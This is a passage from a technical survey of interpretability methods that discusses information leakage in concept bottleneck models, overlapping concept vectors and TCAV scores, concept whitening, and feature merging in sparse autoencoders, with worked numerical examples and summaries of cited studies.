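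They then corrected randomly chosen concepts in a probability model and a logit model, both trained on images of squares, ellipses and hearts with independent concepts. The corrections raised the probability model's accuracy and lowered the logit model's. Logits have no natural value for "true", so they had set them to a high or low percentile of the unit's usual outputs, which might have caused the difference. To check, they compared two logit models that differed only in the size of their label predictors. The model with the smaller label predictor was more impure, and corrections lowered its accuracy.

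Leaked information can also come from outside the concept set. In another experiment, the researchers gave 75% of the training images a background shade that depended on the image's class. On clean test images, the model trained this way detected concepts about as accurately as a model trained on clean images, but it often predicted the wrong label. The concepts fully determine the label in these data, so accurate detectors should have been enough. The researchers attribute the errors to the detectors' outputs, which also encoded the background, and to the label predictor's reliance on that information. Both impurity scores were higher for this model, although neither measures the background directly.

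Parisini and colleagues put numbers on the harm. They replaced every concept output with its true value and measured how far accuracy fell below that of a label predictor trained on the true concepts. As before, λ is the weight on concept accuracy:

| Data | Model | Concept accuracy | Task accuracy | Shortfall after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tables of numbers | Probabilities, λ = 5 | 99.3% | 99.0% | 0 points |
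| Tables of numbers | Logits, λ = 5 | 99.5% | 99.1% | 30.1 points |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.1 | 100% | 100% | 0 points |
| 3D shapes | Probabilities, λ = 0.01 | 100% | 100% | 67.4 points |

In the last row, the concept predictions contained essentially no mistakes, so the "corrections" only rounded the scores to 0 or 1. Yet accuracy fell from 100% to about 33%, a drop that could not have been predicted from either of the usual accuracy figures.

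### Scores based on mutual information

The oracle impurity score doesn't measure extra information about the final label. It also penalises inaccuracy. For five models in *Certified, Not Explained* (2026), 54% to 60% of the squared score came from how well detectors predicted their own concepts.

Parisini and colleagues proposed two scores based on entropy and mutual information. The entropy *H*(*y*) is the uncertainty about *y*, and the mutual information *I*(*a*; *b*) is the amount by which knowing *a* reduces the uncertainty about *b*. Let *c*ᵢ be the true label for concept *i*, *ĉ*ᵢ the detector's output and *y* the final label. The concepts-task leakage score is

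CTLᵢ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *y*)/*H*(*y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *y*)/*H*(*y*))

and the interconcept leakage score is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ)/√(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ)/√(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ)))

Each score is the information in the detectors' outputs minus the information in the true concept labels, averaged over concepts or pairs of concepts. In the example with A, B and C, the final label is "yes" with probability 0.75 when A is true, so knowing that A is true removes 0.19 of the 1 bit of uncertainty about the final label. If the output of A's detector completely determined the final label, its CTL would be 1 − 0.19 = 0.81.

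Across six datasets, CTL's correlation with the shortfall after correction ranged from 0.54 to 0.84, and it was higher than the oracle score's on every dataset. ICL had a higher correlation than the oracle score on only three. CTL has an advantage in this comparison because both it and the shortfall concern the final label.

Parisini and colleagues used these scores to identify four causes of leakage:

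- **Weak concept supervision.** Leakage rose when λ was small. Raising λ reduced it but never to zero, and values above about 10 often harmed training.
- **Outputs that are too expressive.** Logits leaked more than probabilities when the true concepts were yes-or-no.
- **Missing concepts.** Removing about a third of the concepts increased leakage in eight of nine comparisons.
- **A label predictor that is too simple.** A linear layer can't compute some combinations of concepts, so training pushes part of the computation into the detectors. This increased leakage in seven of nine comparisons.

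Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, take all the concepts together. They measure what the outputs add to someone who already knows every true concept label:

*I*(*y*; *ĉ* | *c*) = *H*(*y* | *c*) − *H*(*y* | *ĉ*, *c*)

*Tree-Based Leakage Inspection and Control in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) had already used this definition. To estimate leakage defined this way, Makonnen and colleagues train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the detectors' outputs, then compare their average prediction losses. In synthetic data with known sources of leakage, the estimate generally fell as the researchers reduced the leakage. Boosted decision trees were the most reliable classifiers, while random forests often gave negative estimates, even though the true quantity cannot be negative.

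For the digits without 4s and 5s, the true labels leave 1 bit of uncertainty about odd or even. An accuracy of 69% implies that the scores supply at least 0.11 bits, all of it leakage. But Makonnen and colleagues' measure must be zero for the bottleneck with all three of A, B and C, because the true concepts already determine the final label and the outputs can add nothing. Each unit still carries information about the other two concepts, which ICL is designed to detect. Makonnen and colleagues' measure can, however, detect information that outputs reveal only in combination, which CTL misses because it is computed one output at a time.

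A low score on any of these measures doesn't prove that a model relies on its concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) reports these averages, each from a single training run:

| Model | CTL | ICL |
|---|---|---|
| Concept bottleneck model | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic concept bottleneck model | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based concept bottleneck model | 0.002 | 0.000 |

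The energy-based model looks almost free of leakage because it predicts the final label from the image instead of from its concepts.

### The case against concept embedding models

A concept embedding model produces two vectors for each concept, one for "present" and one for "absent". It blends them according to the concept's predicted probability and passes the blend to the label predictor. The concept labels supervise only the probability, so the vectors can carry almost any other information about the input that helps with the final task.

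Parisini and colleagues found leakage in the vectors of concept embedding models. At every setting tested, a concept's vectors formed fine groups that matched the final label and the other concepts, rather than the two clusters expected if they represented only a yes-or-no concept. Stronger concept supervision made the vectors more informative about their own concept but also about the others. Leakage in the probabilities fell at the same time, so anyone checking only the probabilities would have thought the model was improving. The researchers conclude that concept embedding models are not interpretable.

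Estimates of mutual information depend on the number of dimensions, so the researchers couldn't subtract the information in the true labels from the information in the vectors, as CTL and ICL require. This has little effect on their interconcept result, because the true concepts in those datasets were independent or nearly so. It affects the result for the final label more, because even a perfect concept vector would carry some information about that label. The evidence that the vectors leak is strong, but whether this makes the whole model uninterpretable depends on what one wants from an explanation.

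### Hard outputs and independent training

The obvious remedy is to pass on only hard outputs, 0 or 1. *Towards learning to explain with concept bottleneck models* (2022) tested this on synthetic data whose concepts carried no information about the final label. Accuracy stayed high with soft outputs but fell to about 50% with hard ones, as it should.

Thresholding alone isn't quite enough. A hard detector still makes mistakes, and if they follow a pattern, a label predictor trained on its outputs can learn to use that pattern. Independent training prevents this because the label predictor learns only from true concept labels. Parisini and colleagues combine thresholding and independent training in what they call a hard model.

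The cost depends on whether the concepts are sufficient for the task. Koh and colleagues found that independently trained models had about the same task error as ordinary networks on their knee and bird data. Parisini and colleagues compared hard models with soft models trained under strong concept supervision:

| Problem | Data | Soft | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concepts missing | Tables of numbers | 79.9% | 78.7% |
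| | 2D shapes | 68.2% | 70.1% |
| | 3D shapes | 67.5% | 65.3% |
| Label predictor too simple | Tables of numbers | 77.6% | 71.3% |
| | 2D shapes | 98.3% | 92.8% |
| | 3D shapes | 99.8% | 85.4% |

Hard outputs reduced accuracy only slightly when concepts were missing, but only because strong supervision had already kept the soft models from recovering much of the lost accuracy. Models that are free to leak can be far more accurate. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) reports that, on bird photographs with only 22 concepts, an independently trained model reached 47.6% accuracy, compared with 73.3% for a model with 500 additional unlabelled units.

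Even hard outputs can carry a surprising amount of information if there are many of them. Mahinpei and colleagues invented meaningless concepts by drawing random boundaries through the space of digit images and labelling each image by the side on which it fell. They then predicted odd or even from these concepts:

| Random concepts | Hard | Soft |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.8% | 59.2% |
| 10 | 73.3% | 82.7% |
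| 100 | 78.3% | 92.4% |

Each answer narrows down where an image lies, and enough answers locate it fairly well. *Eliminating Information Leakage in Hard Concept Bottleneck Models* (2024) counts this as leakage through irrelevant concepts. It isn't leakage by Parisini's and Makonnen's definitions, because a true label can't carry more information than itself. A long list of hard concepts can still predict a label well even if none of them is a sensible reason for it.

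### Side channels

Another response to missing concepts is to pass the extra information through an explicit side channel. This is a set of unlabelled units, or a direct connection from the input, that the label predictor can use alongside the concepts. Parisini and colleagues warn that the label predictor may rely so heavily on the side channel that the concepts hardly affect its predictions.

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that leakage can be benign if the extra units hold the information about the final label that the concepts lack, and if the information about each concept stays in the part of the model that a correction changes. The proposed training method encourages this by adding a loss for errors the model makes after all the concepts are set to their true values. The bird model with 500 extra units was trained this way, and correcting its concepts raised its accuracy.

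For a given bird species, this model and the independently trained model shared an average of 4.3 of their five most heavily weighted units. Two independently trained models shared 4.5. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the leaky model uses concepts in much the same way. The overlap suggests that the concepts keep their relative importance, but 500 small weights can add up to a large effect. The 26-percentage-point gap in accuracy shows that the extra units determine many of the answers, which the concepts can't explain.

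Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) proved in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* that the two conditions also don't guarantee that corrections help. The following example adapts their construction. Suppose a fruit's price starts at 0 and rises by 1 if it is red and by 3 if it is ripe, and the two properties are independent. The model has a detector for "red" and one side unit, which stores 1 if ripeness differs from the *predicted* value of "red" and 0 if they match. The label predictor must therefore compare the side unit with the predicted value of "red" to recover ripeness.

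Suppose a red, ripe fruit has a price of 4, and the detector wrongly outputs "not red". The side unit is 1, so the label predictor correctly infers "ripe" and predicts a price of 3. Someone then corrects "red" to 1. The side unit is still 1, so the label predictor now infers "not ripe" and predicts a price of 1, which increases the error from 1 to 3. Raising the value of ripeness can make this harm arbitrarily large. The example also comes arbitrarily close to satisfying Espinosa Zarlenga's conditions as the detector's mistakes become rarer.

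Most people will correct only a few concepts, so Verghese and colleagues also tested partial corrections on bird photographs, using 80 sets of 50 concepts. With the loss proposed by Espinosa Zarlenga, correcting all 50 concepts slightly reduced the average error. But in 91.2% of the random correction orders, the error rose above its starting level at least once. The researchers then added a second loss that penalises any single correction that makes the answer worse. This reduced the proportion to 51.4% and the average worst increase in error by 93%, while accuracy stayed at about 78%. Harm was common without the second loss, but the worst increases were already small. Harm was greater when the chosen concepts left more of the final label unexplained.

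### Leakage without a proxy, and a proxy without leakage

Makonnen and colleagues call leakage an instance of shortcut learning, in which a model exploits an unintended pattern that works in training. Espinosa Zarlenga objects that equating the two hides where shortcuts come from. A proxy concerns which input features a concept detector uses to decide whether a concept is present, while leakage concerns the information its output carries beyond that decision.

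The experiment with background shades is probably a case of leakage without a proxy. The detectors still recognised their concepts on clean images, so they hadn't replaced the concepts with the background, but their outputs appear to have carried information about it. The torus and icosphere that Heidemann and colleagues always showed together are an example of a proxy without leakage. The icosphere detector had mostly learned to detect the torus. On images like those in training, its thresholded output matches the icosphere label and carries no other information, so every leakage score is zero, but the detector is wrong whenever only one of the shapes is present.

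The remedies therefore can't replace each other. Hard outputs don't remove a proxy, because a detector can still respond to the wrong shape when its output is limited to 0 or 1. Training on images where the concepts vary separately removes the reason to learn a proxy, but it doesn't prevent leakage, since the units for A, B and C leaked even though their concepts were independent.

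## Overlapping concept directions in activation space

CAVs, linear probes and steering vectors all represent a concept as a direction in a layer's activation space. If two concepts tend to occur together in the examples, the directions fitted for them can be very similar, even if the network keeps the concepts completely separate.

### Where the overlap comes from

Suppose a network encodes the thousand pictures of fruit in a very simple way. It adds a vector **p** to the activations if the fruit is red and a vector **q** if the fruit is round:

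**a** = *x***p** + *y***q** + noise

Here *x* and *y* are the true labels for "red" and "round", each 1 or 0. The vectors **p** and **q** have length 1 and are perpendicular, so the network's representations of colour and shape do not overlap.

The simplest way to estimate the "red" direction is to average the activations for red fruit and subtract the average for all other fruit. Since 80% of the red fruit is round, its average is **p** + 0.8**q**. Only 20% of the other fruit is round, so its average is 0.2**q**. The difference is

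**v**(red) = **p** + 0.6**q**

and the same calculation for "round" gives 0.6**p** + **q**. The cosine similarity of these two vectors is (0.6 + 0.6)/(1 + 0.36) = 0.88, while that of the true directions is 0. Adding more pictures of the same kind averages out the noise but leaves the 0.6**q** in place.

If half the pictures contain each concept and the labels have correlation *r*, the cosine is 2*r*/(1 + *r*²). It is 0.20 at a correlation of 0.1, 0.55 at 0.3 and more than 0.99 at 0.96. Even a modest correlation therefore produces a noticeable overlap.

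### Decoding and encoding directions

Kim and colleagues fitted CAVs with a linear classifier, which generally finds a different direction from the difference of averages. Doumanoglou, Driessens and Zarpalas (2025), in *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence*, explain why a concept needs two directions. We can detect the concept, and locate it in an image, by taking the product of the decoding direction with the activations. When the concept appears, the activations move along the encoding direction, so that is the right direction for testing how a prediction responds to the concept.

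A good decoding direction has to cancel everything else that varies. In the fruit model with almost no noise, a classifier for "red" learns a direction perpendicular to **q**, so that roundness has no effect on its score. That direction is **p** if **p** and **q** are perpendicular, but **p** − 0.6**q** if they have a cosine of 0.6. In the second case, the vector detects red perfectly, but adding it to the activations would add some redness and remove some roundness.

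The difference of averages estimates the encoding direction, and it goes wrong in a different situation. These are calculations for the fruit model with almost no noise:

| Cosine of **p** and **q** | Correlation of the labels | Cosine of the differences of averages | Cosine of the decoding directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.6 | 0.88 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0 | 0.60 | −0.60 |
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.97 | −0.60 |

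The difference of averages is correct when the labels are uncorrelated, but otherwise it includes part of the other concept's direction. The decoding direction is unaffected by the correlation here only because the noise is tiny. If the noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 in every direction, equal to that of the labels, the colour component alone no longer determines whether something is red, so the classifier also relies on shape. Its "red" direction becomes roughly **p** + 0.37**q**, and the "red" and "round" vectors have a cosine of 0.65.

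Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022), in *Navigating Neural Space*, compared the classifier's vector with the difference of averages on images where they could find the true encoding direction. They stamped a date and time on some photographs of skin lesions, brightened some x-rays of hands, and changed single body parts of computer-generated birds. They took the change in activations between two versions of the same image as the true direction. In every convolutional layer of the network they examined, the difference of averages was closer to this direction, but the classifier's vector better separated images with the concept from images without it. A high AUC is therefore weak evidence that a vector points in the concept's true direction.

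*From Stories to Features* (Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap in language models. The researchers built vectors for 1,036 pairs of opposed concepts, such as formality and casualness, from the average activations on matched stories. With eight stories per side, the vectors separated new stories with median AUCs of 0.81 to 0.93, but two vectors for the same pair, fitted to different sets of eight, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 500 stories per side, the cosine rose to more than 0.99.

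The choice of direction can change an explanation. Pahde and colleagues trained networks on ten classes of synthetic birds, each defined by a single body part, so the networks had to use that part. The part's TCAV score should therefore be far from 0.5, the value for a concept with no consistent effect. Directions computed from averages gave the most extreme possible score in all three networks tested, while classifier vectors did so in only one. However, the researchers recommend the classifier's vector for detecting a concept.

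Their advice assumes that everything else in the images varies independently of the concept, and they leave correlated concepts to future work. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that when something else does correlate with the concept, the difference of averages points to a mixture of the two. It therefore recommends taking all the examples from one class. For example, if most of the images with timestamps show melanomas, comparing melanomas with and without timestamps keeps the appearance of melanomas out of the "timestamp" vector. This doesn't separate timestamps from rulers if the two tend to appear together within the class.

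### Entangled concept vectors

Nicolson and colleagues call a CAV for one concept entangled with a second concept if the CAV gives every example of the second concept a higher score than every example without it. For "red" and "round", this means that

**a**⁺ · **v**(red) > **a**⁻ · **v**(red)

for all activations **a**⁺ of round fruit and **a**⁻ of fruit that is not round.

Taken literally, the definition is too strict to catch most overlap. A valid "red" vector must score a red banana above a green melon, and an entangled one must also score the melon above the banana. No vector can do both, so none counts as entangled if the set of pictures contains both fruits. The vector **p** + 0.6**q** therefore counts as unentangled, although it contains roundness. In their experiments, Nicolson and colleagues use cosine similarity between CAVs, which also detects partial overlap.

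They generated images containing several small objects, each with its own colour, shape and texture, and trained a network on each of three versions of the data:

| Relation between "red" and "triangle" | Similarity of the two CAVs |
|---|---|
| All combinations equally likely | No positive association |
| Only triangles are red, but triangles can have other colours | Small positive association |
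| Every red object is a triangle and every triangle is red | Almost as similar as two CAVs for the same concept |

CAVs for mutually exclusive concepts, such as "red" and "blue", often had negative cosines with each other, so the "red" vector also means "not blue" and "not green". Nicolson and colleagues suggest that the network's representation encodes this exclusion, but the fitting procedure alone can produce negative cosines. Suppose each picture shows one object in one of three equally common colours, and the network encodes the colours in perpendicular directions. Subtracting the average activation for the other pictures from the average for red pictures gives the red direction minus half of the blue and half of the green. Any two vectors computed this way have a cosine of −0.5.

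The choice of negative examples can also create overlap. Nicolson and colleagues trained a network to recognise melanomas and fitted CAVs for clinical concepts. With random images as negatives, the CAVs were only 50% to 65% accurate, so they switched to images in which doctors had marked the feature as absent, which raised accuracy to between 60% and 75%. But the vector for "regular vascular structures" then had a positive cosine with only one other vector, the one for "irregular vascular structures" (0.11), which should mean nearly the opposite. The researchers suspect that the shared negatives caused this. If both vectors come from comparisons with lesions that have no visible vessels, both will partly represent "vessels are visible". They conclude that neither set of clinical CAVs gives meaningful TCAV scores.

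### How a TCAV score mixes two sensitivities

For the "red" vector from the fruit pictures, the directional derivative that TCAV uses is

*S* = ∇*h* · **v**(red) = ∇*h* · **p** + 0.6 ∇*h* · **q**

This is the sensitivity to red plus 0.6 times the sensitivity to roundness. If an apple classifier uses only roundness, the first term is zero and the second is positive for every apple. "Red" then gets a TCAV score of 1, the same as "round".

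TCAV counts only the sign of *S*, so in this example a small overlap distorts the score as much as a large one. At a correlation of 0.1, the second term shrinks to 0.1 ∇*h* · **q** but stays positive, so the TCAV score is still 1. Overlap can also reverse a conclusion. If red lowers the apple score by 0.5 and roundness raises it by 1, *S* is −0.5 + 0.6 = 0.1, and red appears to raise the apple score. Refitting the vector against different random photographs, as Kim and colleagues recommend, doesn't reveal the problem if the same overlap is present every time.

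Nicolson and colleagues observed this effect for the class "striped triangles", whose label depends only on stripes and triangles. When all combinations were equally likely, only those two concepts had high TCAV scores across several layers. When only triangles could be red, "red" had a high score too. The researchers think the network probably did not use red, because it recognised all 2,374 test images that contained a striped triangle.

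That perfect record includes striped triangles in other colours, so the network can recognise them without red, but red could still have affected its output. Every striped red object in these data is a striped triangle, so a network that used red as extra evidence would make no mistakes. Testing the network on images of striped red squares would show whether the TCAV score is misleading or correct.

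### Pushing the directions apart

In *Post-Hoc Concept Disentanglement*, Erogullari, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2025) tried to correct CAVs after fitting them. They used CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs with labels for 40 attributes. "Beard" and "necktie" both occur mostly in pictures of men, and their CAVs point in similar directions. The full table of cosine similarities shows two large blocks of overlapping vectors, one for attributes more common in pictures of women and one for those more common in pictures of men.

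The researchers started from differences of averages and added a penalty for overlap:

*L* = *L*(CAV) + α ‖**CC**ᵀ − **I**‖²

Each row of **C** is one concept's vector, so **CC**ᵀ contains the dot products of all pairs of vectors. The penalty is the sum of the squared differences between the entries of **CC**ᵀ and those of the identity matrix **I**, which has 1s on the diagonal and 0s elsewhere. It is zero when all the vectors have length 1 and are perpendicular. The first term keeps each vector close to its original fit, and α sets the balance between this term and the penalty. A variant gives extra weight to chosen pairs of concepts.

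They tested this on two image networks, using CelebA and synthetic birds in which most types of beak came with a particular type of tail 70% of the time. After 300 rounds of training, the vectors were perpendicular or nearly perpendicular. The average AUC typically rose at first, then fell and settled slightly below its starting value. The change varied by concept, and on CelebA "pale skin" gained the most and "young" lost the most. In a separate test with α ranging from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10¹⁰, values between about 0.0001 and 1 gave perpendicular vectors with a higher AUC than no penalty, while much larger values made the AUC collapse.

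Erogullari and colleagues use AUC as a stand-in for whether a vector still points in the right direction, though Pahde, who worked on both papers, had already found that the two can diverge. The fruit model shows how misleading the stand-in can be. With perpendicular true directions and noise of 0.5, the calculated AUCs for "red" are:

| Vector | AUC for "red" |
|---|---|
| **p** + 0.6**q**, the difference of averages | 0.935 |
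| **p** + 0.37**q**, the classifier's direction | 0.940 |
| **p**, the true direction | 0.921 |

Pushing the vectors apart moves the "red" vector down this table, so its AUC rises and then falls below its starting value, as in the experiments. The true direction has the lowest AUC because it no longer uses roundness as a proxy for red. A small drop in AUC on correlated data can therefore be a sign that the separation worked. Data where the concepts vary independently would provide a fairer test.

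### Side effects of steering

Steering changes a model's output by adding a concept's vector to the model's activations or by removing the activations' component along that vector. When concept vectors overlap, steering one concept also changes others. For example, adding the "red" vector **p** + 0.6**q** to the fruit activations adds 60% as much roundness as redness.

Erogullari and colleagues visualized the effect by encoding face images with a generative model, changing the encodings, and decoding them back into images. The ordinary "necktie" vector added a necktie, but in some faces it also added a moustache or glasses. The vector from their method added the necktie with much less change to the rest of the face. This comparison is based on a few example images, not a count of unwanted changes.

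In a second experiment, they measured the side effects of removing a concept direction. They stamped a date on 40% of the pictures of blond people and on 0.5% of the others, so that a network learning to recognise blond hair would use the stamp as a shortcut. They also added a white box to half of the stamped pictures and to 10% of the rest. The network did badly when every test picture had a stamp. Removing the ordinary "timestamp" direction helped slightly on those pictures but substantially lowered accuracy on clean ones, because it also removed useful information. Removing the perpendicular vector instead gave good accuracy on both sets.

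This is stronger evidence than that from the faces, because accuracy on clean pictures measures the damage directly. But the researchers placed the stamps and boxes themselves, as separate objects with no natural connection. Real attributes such as a beard and a moustache may share features inside the network, and the experiment doesn't show how well the method handles those.

Measuring only whether the intended concept appears would miss these side effects. Scherbakov and colleagues steered three language models along their concept vectors and had another model rate the answers for relevance, fluency and how strongly they expressed the concept. The best settings averaged 1.18 to 1.27 out of 2. These ratings show that the vectors work, but an answer that became more honest and also more formal could still get full marks.

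### Concept whitening

Chen and colleagues argue for shaping the activations during training instead of correcting the vectors afterwards. Their concept whitening layer replaces one of a network's normalisation layers, and it has three steps:

1. **Centre.** Subtract the average activation vector. Otherwise, if all the activations lie far from the origin in the same direction, the vectors for all concepts will look alike.
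2. **Decorrelate.** Multiply by a matrix **W** for which **W**ᵀ**W** = **Σ**⁻¹, where **Σ** is the covariance matrix of the activations. Every axis then has a variance of 1 and no correlation with any other axis.
3. **Rotate.** Turn the axes so that examples of each concept have the highest possible average value on that concept's own axis. A rotation leaves the axes uncorrelated.

Training alternates between the network's main task and the rotation, updating the rotation every 20 batches with separate sets of images for the concepts. A network that was already trained needed only one more pass through the data. The accuracy of four standard networks at recognising 365 kinds of place changed by at most 0.6 percentage points.

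To measure separation, Chen and colleagues divided the average similarity between images of different concepts by the average similarity between images of the same concept. The ratio was 0.94 in an ordinary network, 0.35 with whitening, and 0.85 in a network trained to classify the concepts without whitening, so learning to tell concepts apart doesn't by itself separate their directions. But each test image was a crop of a single labelled object, such as an airplane or a bed, so the results are limited evidence about concepts that appear together. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that full decorrelation may be too strict for pairs such as "airplane" and "sky".

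The fruit model shows why. Without noise, whitening and rotating its activations gives these scores, apart from a constant and a change of scale:

| Fruit | "Red" axis | "Round" axis |
|---|---|---|
| Red and round | 2 | 2 |
| Red only | 3 | −1 |
| Round only | −1 | 3 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 |

The "red" axis is three times the "red" label minus the "round" label. It ranks all the red fruit above all the rest, and across the thousand pictures it has no correlation with the "round" axis. But the four groups have four different scores, so a second model could recover both colour and shape from the "red" axis alone. The score on each axis also completely determines the score on the other. For example, a score of 3 on one always means a score of −1 on the other. Uncorrelated axes cannot reproduce labels that have a correlation of 0.6, so whitening has to distort at least one of the labels.

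### What a summary score can hide

In Mahinpei and colleagues' whitened digit network, a classifier could predict any of three concepts from any axis, even though the axes had passed Chen and colleagues' purity tests. The network's task was to recognise digits below 4 in images of the digits 1 to 6. The researchers aligned one axis with "is 1" and another with "is 2", and left six axes free. Most attempts produced a high AUC for only one of the two concepts, so they examined a run in which both exceeded 0.9. The classifier used an axis's whole activation map, instead of the single summary number used to compute the AUC, and was over 95% accurate for every pairing of concept and axis.

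This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "no" is right 83% of the time if the six digits are equally common. The result still shows that the maps carry a lot of information that the summary scores don't capture, but it doesn't show that the network used this information. The network's final layer receives only one pooled number per axis, which is close to the summary that the AUC test uses. The danger is greater when whitening comes earlier in a network, because the later layers then receive the full maps.

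Mahinpei and colleagues suggest minimising the mutual information between axes, but only if the concepts are independent. This would also remove dependence that correlation misses. For correlated concepts, Chen and colleagues propose grouping related ones, such as "airplane" and "sky", into a shared subspace and decorrelating only the groups from each other.

### If the network itself uses overlapping directions

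Making concept vectors perpendicular improves them only if the network's own directions are perpendicular. Suppose a network encodes "red" and "round" along unit vectors **p** and **q**, which have a cosine of 0.6, and someone estimates both correctly from a balanced set of pictures. Rotating the two vectors apart by equal angles until they are perpendicular turns the "red" vector into a multiple of **p** − 0.33**q**. Steering with it would add redness and remove a third as much roundness. A similar error with faces would be a "necktie" vector that removes moustaches, which one could test for by applying it to faces that have them.

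*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) gives a theoretical reason to expect perpendicular concept directions. In its proof, changing one concept moves the activations exactly along the direction that the concept's classifier uses and doesn't change the outputs of the other concepts' classifiers, so the directions must be perpendicular. But the proof applies to models that handle new combinations of concepts correctly, and real models often fail to do so, as the detectors did with the yellow-crowned Blue Jay.

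Other work suggests that giving related concepts similar directions can help a network. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to compress and then reconstruct lists of the words in Wikipedia passages. The networks had far fewer dimensions than the 10,000 words, so words had to share directions and interfered with one another. If "December" and "Christmas" often occur together, giving them similar directions lets each word help to reconstruct the other. Interference can therefore be useful, although researchers usually treat it as noise that a network should minimise.

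With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clear clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions but returned when training penalised large weights, a common practice. In a simpler test with 12 correlated features, the network arranged them in a circle when it had few dimensions and made them perpendicular when it had 12. The same correlations can therefore lead to different arrangements, depending on the number of dimensions and the training method.

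These are small networks built for the purpose, but they reproduce patterns found in language models, such as the months arranged in a circle. They also weaken Erogullari and colleagues' argument that a layer with far more neurons than labelled concepts has enough room for perpendicular vectors. The layer has room for 40 such vectors, but the network may also have to store thousands of unlabelled features.

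*Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference, where features share dimensions only because there are too few dimensions, from structural interference, where features share dimensions because they are related in the data. In the structural case, treating the features as independent directions loses information about how they are related. Nicolson and colleagues similarly think that "blue" and "sky" should not be treated as independent.

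Several newer methods therefore don't require concept directions to be perpendicular. Doumanoglou and colleagues dropped that constraint from their earlier method and learned separate decoding and encoding directions for each concept. Their new method recovered the true pairs of directions on synthetic data. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites Erogullari and colleagues' result as a reason to assess concepts jointly, since scoring overlapping concepts one at a time credits each with whatever they share.

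If all the relevant concepts have labels, one can also correct for the correlation without assuming anything about the angle between the true directions. In the fruit data,

**v**(red) − 0.6**v**(round) = (**p** + 0.6**q**) − (0.36**p** + 0.6**q**) = 0.64**p**

which is the true "red" direction apart from its length, whether or not **p** and **q** are perpendicular. A balanced set of pictures gives the same direction. Comparing the corrected vectors for "red" and "round" then shows how much of the original overlap came from the data and how much from the network.

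The correction assumes that the effects of the concepts add up, and it can't remove a concept that nobody has labelled. It also becomes unreliable when the correlation is high. At 0.96, the subtraction leaves only 0.08**p**, so small errors in the two averages can be larger than what remains. At 1, both vectors are **p** + **q**, so no calculation on these averages can recover either direction.

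## Correlated features in sparse autoencoders and single neurons

Correcting a concept vector for its overlap with other concepts requires labels for those concepts. Sparse autoencoders learn without labels, but they can still mix correlated concepts because their training loss depends on which directions in the activations tend to occur together. A dictionary that mixes these concepts can have a lower loss than one that separates them.

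### Why a mixed feature can be cheaper

In the earlier fruit network, ignoring the noise, red and round are represented by perpendicular vectors of length 1, **p** for red and **q** for round. The SAE's loss penalises both reconstruction error and the total weight of the features.

Suppose first that "red" and "round" always occur together, so the activations are either 0 or **p** + **q**. Two pure features reconstruct a red, round fruit with a weight of 1 each, for a total of 2. A single feature along **p** + **q** reconstructs it just as well with a weight of √2, or about 1.41. The mixed feature therefore gives a lower loss, however small the penalty on the weights is.

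In the original thousand pictures, where the correlation is 0.6, the result depends on how many features the dictionary can hold. If it can hold only one, plus the constant that an SAE adds to every reconstruction, these are the calculated errors:

| The single feature | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Responds only to red and adds **p** | 0.25 |
| Responds only to red and adds **p** + 0.6**q** | 0.16 |
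| Responds to both and adds a multiple of **p** + **q** | 0.10 |

The direction in the second row is the one the difference of averages gave for "red". If the labels were independent, a pure feature and an equal mixture would both have an error of 0.25, so mixing lowers the error only because the labels are correlated.

A dictionary with two features can reconstruct every picture exactly with **p** and **q**, so mixing them no longer reduces the error. With three features, the penalty favors a different kind of mixing, in which the dictionary can have one feature for "red and round", one for "red only" and one for "round only". Reconstruction is still exact, but the average total weight per picture falls from 1 to 0.77 and the average number of active features from 1 to 0.6. None of the three features means "red", and the closest one, "red only", does not activate on a red apple. Klotz and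 colleagues call this kind of merging feature composition.

### Merging in a dictionary that is too small

Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Feature Hedging*, studied the case where the dictionary has too little room. They generated activations from two perpendicular directions and trained an SAE with a single feature on them. What it learned depended on how the two directions occurred together:

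| When the second direction is active | What the single feature learned |
|---|---|
| Independently of the first | The first direction only |
| Only when the first is active | The first, plus about a quarter as much of the second |
| In 20% of cases with the first and 10% without it | A mixture under a weak penalty, the first only under a strong one |
| In 10% of cases with the first and 20% without it | The first, minus some of the second |

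A strong penalty helps in the third row because a mixed feature is active more often than a pure one. It doesn't help in the second row, where the second direction never appears alone, or in the last, where subtracting a direction doesn't make the feature active more often. The last result resembles the "red" concept vector that also meant "not blue".

The correlations in the last two rows are only about 0.13 and −0.11, so even weak correlation can cause merging. When the researchers gave the SAE a second feature, it recovered both directions perfectly in these two cases. They conclude that this kind of merging happens because the dictionary is too small. That holds for weakly correlated concepts, but at a correlation of 1 the penalty would favour merging in a dictionary of any size.

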